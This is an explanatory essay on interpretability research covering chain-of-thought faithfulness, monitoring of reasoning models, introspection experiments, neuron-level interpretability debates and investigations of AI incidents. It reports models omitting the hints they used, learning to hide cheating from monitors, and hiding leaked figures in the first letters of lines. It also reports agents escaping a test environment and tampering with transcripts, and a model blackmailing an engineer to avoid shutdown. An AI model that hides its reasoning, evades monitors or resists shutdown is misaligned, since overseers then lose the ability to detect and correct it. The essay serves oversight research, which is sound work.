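*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) reports a similar experiment on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Some prompts began with worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. In others, the user suggested an answer. These nudges lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 reasoning tasks, and the models' written reasoning changed to support the biased answers. For example, the models had to judge whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. Without the nudge, a model reasoned that Rooney plays soccer and that the eighteen is the 18-yard box. With it, the model still identified Rooney as a soccer player, but decided that the eighteen was probably a yard line in American football and called the sentence implausible. Of 426 explanations that supported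 a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

These models reasoned in writing because the prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained models to write long chains of thought by rewarding the answers that follow. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1:

1. They asked a multiple-choice question and recorded the answer.
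2. They asked it again with a hint pointing to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata.
3. If the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint.

Models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason, so the researchers corrected for chance. Suppose that 30% of answers switch to the hinted option and 3% switch to each of the other wrong ones. About 3 of the 30 would then have switched anyway, and the hint explains 90% of the switches. If 18% of the chains mention the hint, the corrected share is

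0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20

In the real experiment, this share was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, and it was lower on harder questions. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

With a detection rate of 25%, a chain that doesn't mention the hint tells a reader very little. If we start at 50% that the model used a hint, and assume that models never mention hints they didn't use, silence lowers the probability only to

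(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.43

Chen and colleagues also trained a model in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded it for giving that answer. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six settings, it mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time.

These experiments show that a hint changed the answer, but not how. Lindsey and colleagues traced one such case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. A user asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, so the answer was 5 × 0.8 = 4. The cosine of 23,423 radians is actually about 0.76, which makes the correct answer 3. In the attribution graph, the 0.8 depended on the user's 4. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to a cosine that would produce it, though its written working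 presented the steps as a forward calculation.

### When the model needs to write

All these hints were easy to use. A model can copy an answer from metadata without writing anything about it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, therefore distinguish written reasoning that justifies an answer from reasoning that computes it. They repeated earlier experiments but made the bad behaviour harder, so that the model had to work something out to misbehave. The models then wrote out the relevant steps where a reader could see them. The models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor.

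The evaluation organisation METR reached a similar result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a clue was too complicated for a model to use without writing out its reasoning, the model almost always wrote about using it.

Editing a model's written reasoning can show whether its answer depends on that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then had the model continue from there. On some tasks the answer hardly ever changed, so the model probably had it before it started writing. On algebra word problems the answer changed often. The same model relied on its written reasoning for some tasks but not others, and a reader couldn't have told which from the style.

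The best argument for reading chains of thought depends on there being many harmful tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Anyone who relies on this argument has to keep measuring what models can do without writing it out.

### Unwritten reasoning in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that when the company stopped its new model, Astra, from writing any reasoning, it could still do far more tasks than earlier models. These included tasks where Astra had to give a number immediately, so it couldn't write its working in the answer instead. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

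OpenAI also measured how much a reader could learn from the reasoning that Astra did write. A second model, the monitor, read a record of Astra's work and answered a question about it, such as whether a planted hint had affected the answer. The score multiplies two shares:

score = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of other cases it correctly clears)

A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing.

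When the monitor read only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the difference came from short or empty chains, and the gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer ones. But in two groups of tests, even Astra's longer chains were less informative than Sol's. In these tests, a planted change shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave what looked like an independent justification in its reasoning, much as GPT-3.5 had done with Wayne Rooney. In one group, which used health questions and a patient's opinion, Astra mentioned the planted information in its final answers more often than Sol did, but a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed those mentions.

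Monitors that saw only a model's actions and answers did better with Astra than with Sol, but some of the improvement is less reassuring than it sounds. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures. The monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid the figures in conspicuous blocks of code, while Sol used subtler methods, such as the first letters of lines.

Another set of tests measured whether a model can control its chain of thought on request, for instance by avoiding certain words or writing only in lowercase. Since long chains are harder to control, the fairest comparison uses chains of similar length. For those between 750 and 1,250 tokens, the success rates were:

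| Model | Followed the instruction about its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI found in earlier work that reasoning models had difficulty controlling their chains of thought even when told that someone was monitoring them, but this finding held for only a few generations of models.

Two examples in the system card show what such control can hide. Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, which it could do because the question only required it to recall a name. On a physics question, it followed an instruction to alternate capital and small letters, but all the equations still appeared in its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside text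 about something else. If that is right, Emmons and colleagues' argument still holds, but for a smaller set of tasks.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, similarly reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the finding probably also applies to Fable 5.2, which anyone can use.

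Nobody has fully explained the change. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't train Astra directly on how its reasoning looked, and quite confident that the network's design didn't cause the increase in control. It occurred during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results, and correlated with the ability to solve problems silently. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing".

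Written reasoning still reveals a good deal. The AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges and found that it sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted area. In a set of runs chosen as likely to produce this behavior, Astra discussed the limits in its chain of thought every time and often crossed them anyway. A reader would have known that it hadn't overlooked the rules. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests that told it to try. When a monitor tuned to catch as much as possible saw both the reasoning and the actions, Astra almost never got a sabotage task past it.

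### Can a model report on its own activations?

If a model writes out less of its reasoning, researchers could ask it about the rest. To test whether its answers are accurate, they have to know what is in its activations before asking. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this by inserting a concept into the activations, a method called concept injection.

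Lindsey had the model read a request to talk about a word, such as "bread", and recorded the activations just before its reply. Subtracting the average for many other words leaves a direction that stands for bread in particular:

v = h(bread) − average h(other words)

In a separate conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one, while adding a multiple of v to the activations in one layer.

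Claude Opus 4.1 reported noticing something and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In one trial, Lindsey injected a direction for text in capital letters, and the model reported a thought related to the words "loud" or "shouting". The model detected nothing if the injection was too weak, and rambled about the concept or became incoherent if it was too strong.

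Naming the concept proves little by itself, because adding a direction for bread makes the model more likely to write "bread" in any blank, including the one after "the injected thought is about". The "yes" that came before is more interesting, and Lindsey checked it in several ways. In 100 trials without an injection, Opus 4.1 never claimed to notice one. Injections also didn't make the model say yes to unrelated questions whose answer is no, so they hadn't just made it more agreeable. And the model reported an injection before it had written anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text.

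Another experiment comes closer to ordinary use. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply to a sentence about a crooked painting. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, but the reason it gave was false, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the "intention".

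Other groups have since repeated the basic experiment on public models. Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, also found a success rate of about 20% with Llama 3.1 8B, but it collapsed when they changed the form of the question. The model was better at judging how strong an injection was, with up to 70% accuracy where guessing would give 25%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied an injection, although its middle layers contained a clear signal of one. When they added an accurate explanation of how a model might introspect to the prompt, the detection rate rose from under 1% to almost 40%, with hardly any more false alarms. A model's denial can therefore be another misleading null result.

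Lederman and Mahowald (2026) offer the most damaging criticism in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*. In the large public models they tested, part of the apparent introspection was inference from how odd the prompt seemed. The models also had some direct access to their own state, but they could detect only that something was unusual, and they often guessed what it was by choosing a common word such as "apple".

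People who ask a model why it gave an answer want to know which of many normal steps mattered, whereas an injection is a large, artificial disturbance. Lindsey's experiments show that a model's statements about itself can depend on its internal state, but they don't justify believing any particular statement.

### Using each to check the other

A model's account of its reasoning is most useful as a hypothesis. If a model writes that it identified Texas before naming the capital, a researcher can swap in California, as Lindsey and colleagues did, and see whether the answer changes to match. The researcher can use the account to choose which of millions of features to examine, then intervene to test whether the step mattered. Some checks don't require access to the activations; asking the question again without the hint was enough to show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning had left something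 out.

| | Inside search finds the step | Inside search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The account mentions it | Probably real, if changing it changes the answer | The model made it up, or the search missed it |
| The account doesn't mention it | The account is incomplete, or the tool is wrong | The step is absent, or both methods missed it |

The lower left cell matters more as models write less. According to akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, Anthropic used tools that turn activations into text on an earlier model and found that, in about 29% of test sessions, the model represented being under evaluation without saying so. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting. The two figures come from different models and tests, but they suggest that counting only what a model writes can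 seriously understate how often it behaves well because it suspects a test. The 29% figure may be unreliable, because a tool that describes activations in fluent English can produce a plausible description even when there is nothing to describe, as the work on random networks showed. The figure would be more informative alongside the rate at which the same tool reports such suspicions in ordinary conversations.

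Another way to look for unwritten steps is the Jacobian lens, which lists words that the activations make a model more likely to produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. The original averages over text positions, some of which add mostly noise. The new version sorts activations into groups, calculates a separate average for each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. In preliminary tests, it more reliably found the intermediate steps a model used.

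Two imperfect checks are better than one only to the extent that they miss different things. If a reader of the chain of thought catches 25% of hidden influences and a lens catches 60%, and their failures are independent, both miss

0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30

or 30% of them. But the lens looks for things that the model could put into words, so neither check will find a calculation that doesn't take that form, such as the running count of characters that a model keeps in order to break lines in the right place. For those, researchers need methods that don't depend on words, such as probes and attribution graphs.

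Developers can also make a check useless by training a model against it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues penalised a coding model whenever its chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on its tests. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes from Astra that auditors need methods beyond the chain of thought. Methods that read activations could fail in the same way if a developer rewarded a model for activations that look innocent, so developers have to keep at least some of these readings out of training.

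## How much of today's largest models has been explained, and is it enough for a check?

In autumn 2026, two researchers gave very different estimates of how well people understand the inside of a language model. Nick Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of the neurons in one public model have a single main job that a person can name. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, put researchers' understanding of the top models below 0.01%, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. The two estimates measure different things, so they could both be right.

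### Labels, prompts and performance

Labels are the easiest thing to count: researchers read the texts that activate each neuron or feature in a sample, then report how many have a clear meaning. Cammarata's 90% is a count of this kind, from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. It is a percentage of "poles". Each neuron has two, because its activation can be positive or negative and each sign may have its own meaning. About 7% of the poles had two related functions, and another 2–4% had no explanation yet.

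A label can correctly describe when part of a model is active without describing what that part does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" to the model's output, both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Choi and colleagues had automatically generated a description of this neuron from the texts that activate it, but that description doesn't mention John.

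Labels can also make two features look alike when only one of them affects the answer. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of May 2026, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that seemed to stand for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feature stood for green as a number in computer code. When they asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature made the model give the code for blue.

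They then collected ten groups of similar-looking features and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change a particular answer. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing would average 0.5. Opus scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature most strongly, which are the usual evidence for a label. It scored 0.355 when it also saw which words each feature promotes and which later features it affects. The sample was small and the cases were chosen to be hard, but the usual evidence hardly helped Opus tell which feature the answer depended on.

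Another measure is the share of prompts for which researchers can trace how the model got its answer. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of their attribution graphs, and no comparable figure seems to exist for the largest models of late 2026. This share can be low even if nearly every part has a good label. Suppose an answer depends on 20 parts, and each label has an independent 90% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is

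0.9^20 = 0.12

This calculation is pessimistic, because an explanation can often still be mostly right when one label is wrong. But a model uses far more than 20 parts for most answers.

The third measure is how well the model still works when researchers replace some of its activations with the values the explanation predicts. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates the effect of doing this with the best sparse autoencoders of the time. Replacing the activations at just one layer usually lowered the model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

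Researchers often reported such results in a way that looked much better:

share recovered = (penalty with the part removed − penalty with the replacement) / (penalty with the part removed − original penalty)

In a made-up example, a model has an average penalty of 2.2 per token. The penalty rises to 10 if we remove the activations, and to 2.4 if we replace them with the autoencoder's version. The share recovered is (10 − 2.4) / (10 − 2.2), or 97%. Almost any replacement would score well on this measure, because removing the activations wrecks the model.

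Bushnaq's comparison with training compute is harsher. Text is partly unpredictable, so suppose that no model could get below 1.7. The avoidable part of the penalty has then risen from 0.5 to 0.7. In the scaling curves Bushnaq used, the avoidable part shrinks roughly in proportion to compute^−0.15, so the replacement has the same effect as dividing the training compute by

(0.7 / 0.5)^(1/0.15) = 9.4

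By this standard, the replacement that recovered 97% preserves about 11% of the model's compute. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied to Bushnaq that the right curve for a given model is hard to find, so such conversions are rough. But Leo Gao of OpenAI agreed that the usual score is misleadingly high.

### The car, the cat and the V

Cammarata helped establish the view that the essay criticizes. One neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it became the standard example of a neuron with unrelated functions. Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

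Cammarata and Chris Olah had also found a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread over several neurons for dogs. They interpreted this as superposition, with the car feature stored across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit in which a feature is stored and recovered this way.

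Cammarata also retrained the network, which provides better evidence than reinterpreting two old examples. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable. In a retrained version with the same size and training data, but with design changes that engineers had since introduced for other reasons, 99–100% of them were. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one had separate neurons for particular cars. This is evidence against the idea that networks pack unrelated things together when they run short of neurons, which predicts that the small versions would do this most.

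Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain neurons that still seem to detect several different things. During training, such a neuron begins to detect new things related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated things.

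This idea makes the count harder to check, because a patient reader can find a connection between almost any two things. When Bolukbasi and colleagues had people look for patterns in what activated BERT's neurons, they found patterns about as often for random mixtures of neurons as for single neurons. Random directions could also pass the "one main job" test about as often as poles do, so the 90% pass rate for poles matters less than the rate for random directions.

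The figure also depends on the criteria used, as Cammarata acknowledges in a note. Cammarata reports that in the sets examined most closely, the share is nearer 97% if only strong activations count. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and better-designed models probably explain much of the increase since then, but some of it may come from a looser idea of what counts as one job.

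In November 2026, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, published tests that depend less on a reader's judgement. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides most of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. They set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those groups to zero, and the model's penalty rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and another model used the description to do three things:

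- It told passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- It predicted the neuron's strong activations from token to token. When the researchers switched the neuron off and put these predictions in its place, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- It wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is impressive, since a description that merely fitted a few examples would be unlikely to produce a new record. The 95% is less useful than it sounds. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of a thousand, a description that wrongly picks out 5% of the others will produce about 50 false alarms for every real case. The 73% applies to one neuron at a time, and the model would probably work less well if descriptions replaced all its neurons at once, because the errors would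 add up.

Shone and Dunlap, whose study Anthropic published, support part of Cammarata's case. They looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron with several meanings may therefore cause little confusion, just as "bank" rarely confuses anyone in a sentence about rivers. They also found that a model usually stores a fact across many neurons, so changing one rarely makes the model get the fact wrong. Most of these neurons, however, stand for something related to the fact.

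### What 0.01% could mean

Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, so the first complaint is fair, though Potts made it three weeks before the technical paper came out. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Hilton objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

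Hilton probably meant 0.01% as "almost nothing", not as the result of a count. But counting the interactions between neurons can easily give a figure that small. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, which form more than a trillion pairs. Someone who had labelled 90% of the neurons and also worked out how 100 million of the pairs interact would have covered less than 0.01% of the pairs. This is a harsh measure, since most pairs surely matter very little. Still, someone could know what every neuron represents and not understand how the neurons work together.

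Hilton's organisation also sets a high standard for an explanation. It looks for mathematical accounts of a network that would let someone estimate how it behaves on untried inputs. Cammarata is mostly asking whether researchers can study a network's own parts directly, without first training a second network to untangle them. Similarly, a biologist can study cells directly and still be very far from predicting what an animal will do. Cammarata has accepted that some readers took the claims too far, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

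Much of the published detail also comes from models much smaller than the largest ones. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but Kimi K3 is 80 times as large as the model Tigges and colleagues analysed. Outsiders can't inspect the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how one of the results changes with size. The study measured how many neurons 23 public models need on each token if their penalty may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. By that measure, larger models are tidier. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needs about twenty times as many per token. The neurons may all be easy to read, and an account of one token is still twenty times as long.

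Some of what a model does may have no short description. If the neurons fall into groups, a person could describe the groups and skip the members. Otherwise, the list could already be as short as an accurate account gets. The weak activations that Tigges and colleagues set to zero may also lack a short description. Zeroing them raised the penalty by 2.9%. In the made-up example, that would take the penalty from 2.2 to 2.264 and the avoidable part from 0.5 to 0.564, which on the same curve is like dividing the training compute by 2.2. Together, the weak activations do something useful, and it may consist of millions of small adjustments, each with its own reason, like the miscellaneous facts about balloons and clowns that Lillicrap and Kording thought nobody could condense.

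Nobody has shown that such a remainder exists in language models, or how big it is. InceptionV1 is a reason for caution about declaring one. Much of the difficulty in understanding its last layer came from researchers' tools and the network's design, though for years they thought the layer was too tangled to understand.

### Why two teams changed course

Two of the leading interpretability teams have stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal. One of them, at Google DeepMind, had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, but in March 2025 it reported negative results for them on practical tasks. In one test, probes had to detect harmful requests, including disguised ones unlike the training examples. An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations did this better than probes that used the autoencoder's features. Those features were supposed to be closer to the model's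 real concepts, so probes using them should have worked better on unfamiliar disguises. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues used *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* to announce a broader shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring whether their methods help. The essay says that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. A method that explains how a model completes an abbreviation may not help explain why an agent went wrong after ten hours of work.

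In a talk about the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. The model often wrote that it was probably being tested, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers found directions in the activations that represented this suspicion, suppressed them, and checked whether the model then behaved worse. They could do this without knowing what the rest of the network was doing.

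Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that it had focused mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the newest models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Another is that Claude and other systems have done real harm, and the company has to find out why. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, a natural question for people who study activations. The team still does some basic research, including work on how models generalise from their training.

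These decisions are weak evidence about whether a full explanation is possible. A team may drop a project because it has failed, is slow, or has been displaced by something more urgent, and both teams mention urgent problems. The decisions are better evidence about timing, since the people with the best access to the largest models don't expect a full explanation soon enough to rely on it. Anthropic's announcement came after Cammarata's essay and the follow-up papers, so the good news about neurons did not lead the team to put full reverse engineering first again.

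### An investigation with the lid off

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of several incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems. The models were doing security exercises, and their prompts said they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which wrote repeatedly that everything it could reach was simulated.

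In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to think their targets were part of the exercise. In September, it conceded that it had been too confident about the model's beliefs, because its only evidence was the model's own statements. Its researchers used several methods on the Mythos 5 case for the second assessment.

| Method | Did it need the activations? | Result |
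|---|---|---|
| Read the model's written reasoning | No | The model kept saying that it was in a simulation, and sometimes noted that its next step would work either way |
| Show fresh copies of the model single pieces of evidence, without the history | No | They were much more likely to take the evidence as a sign of a real system |
| Change the evidence partway through and run the model again | No | Clearer signs of reality hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable |
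| Ask follow-up questions | No | Its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see them |
| Examine the activations | Yes | Weak signs that some statements disagreed with its internal state, or were more confident than it |

Most of what Anthropic learned came from the first four rows. The reruns are especially informative because they show what the model's actions depended on. If the model had continued only because it believed it was in a simulation, stronger evidence against that belief should have stopped it more often.

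But those methods can't easily distinguish a model whose reasoning led it to a mistaken belief from one that wrote down a convenient excuse, because both would ignore the clues and produce the same text. Activations could in principle distinguish them, since the model should represent its situation differently in the two cases while it writes. Anthropic's researchers looked for such a difference and found only a hint of one. They concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but left open to what extent it had represented the systems as real. They also searched its training for the cause of this behavior and didn't find a definite one.

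Even so, this case shows why a company would want to read activations. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's chain of thought would have caught the incidents. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have caught it.

In another incident, in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and that the agents had tampered with parts of roughly 7% of those METR evaluated. The investigators could no longer even question the main model. METR's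 91-page report doesn't contain the word "activation". As far as the published reports show, nobody examined this model's activations during or after the incident, so the lack of findings about them is not evidence about what they contained.

An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release got more information from the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about it. During the audit, some descriptions referred to being tested when Opus 4.6 had written nothing of the kind, which a transcript could not have shown.

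The training doesn't reward the descriptions for being true, though, and two copies of a model could in principle develop a private code that reads like sensible English. The researchers therefore used other methods, such as changing the prompt, to check suspicions they would not have had without the tool.

### Confirming one suspicion and ruling out the rest

To confirm a suspicion, researchers need to know what to look for, find it in the activations, and show that changing it changes the behaviour. Goel, Kauvar and Turner did this with several features that all seemed to represent desperation, using a version of the test in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses. Amplifying one of the features made it blackmail the engineer, while amplifying the others did not. The feature that caused blackmail was also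 the only one whose connections to later features suggested acting on desperation rather than just talking about it. The researchers could establish this without explaining the millions of other features in the model. This shows that the feature can cause blackmail, but not that it causes any misbehaviour in ordinary use.

To certify that nothing else is going on, researchers would need a high detection rate for every kind of problem, including kinds nobody has thought of. The present figures are far from good enough. If 2–4% of the poles in Qwen3-32B lack an explanation, 65,000 to 130,000 poles are unexplained, and a harmful mechanism might need only a few. It could also consist entirely of neurons with accurate, harmless labels, just as ordinary words can make up a threat.

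It is hard to rule things out even when searching text, which is much easier to read than activations. Anthropic first looked for incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three. It later discovered that it had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Because the scan found all four known incidents again, it is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's records contain no fifth incident of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence against misbehaviour that doesn't leave similar traces in the transcripts.

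Audits with planted problems can at least measure a detection rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a benchmark in which AI agents had to investigate a model deliberately given bad aims. Agents with the activation descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without seeing the training data. But such a test always contains a problem, and it is always one that the test's designers could imagine.

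Researchers can also narrow the question to what changed in a model during extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of models before and after training that gave them a hidden behaviour. The comparison helped an auditor find the behaviour, because the auditor only had to explain the changes. They used the same approach on public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, so a model could still contain the knowledge even if it failed a test on the subject.

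However, the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at simply flagging harmful text. Comparing a model with an earlier version also can rule out problems only in the changes made since then, because anything the earlier version already contained is in both models and doesn't show up as a difference.
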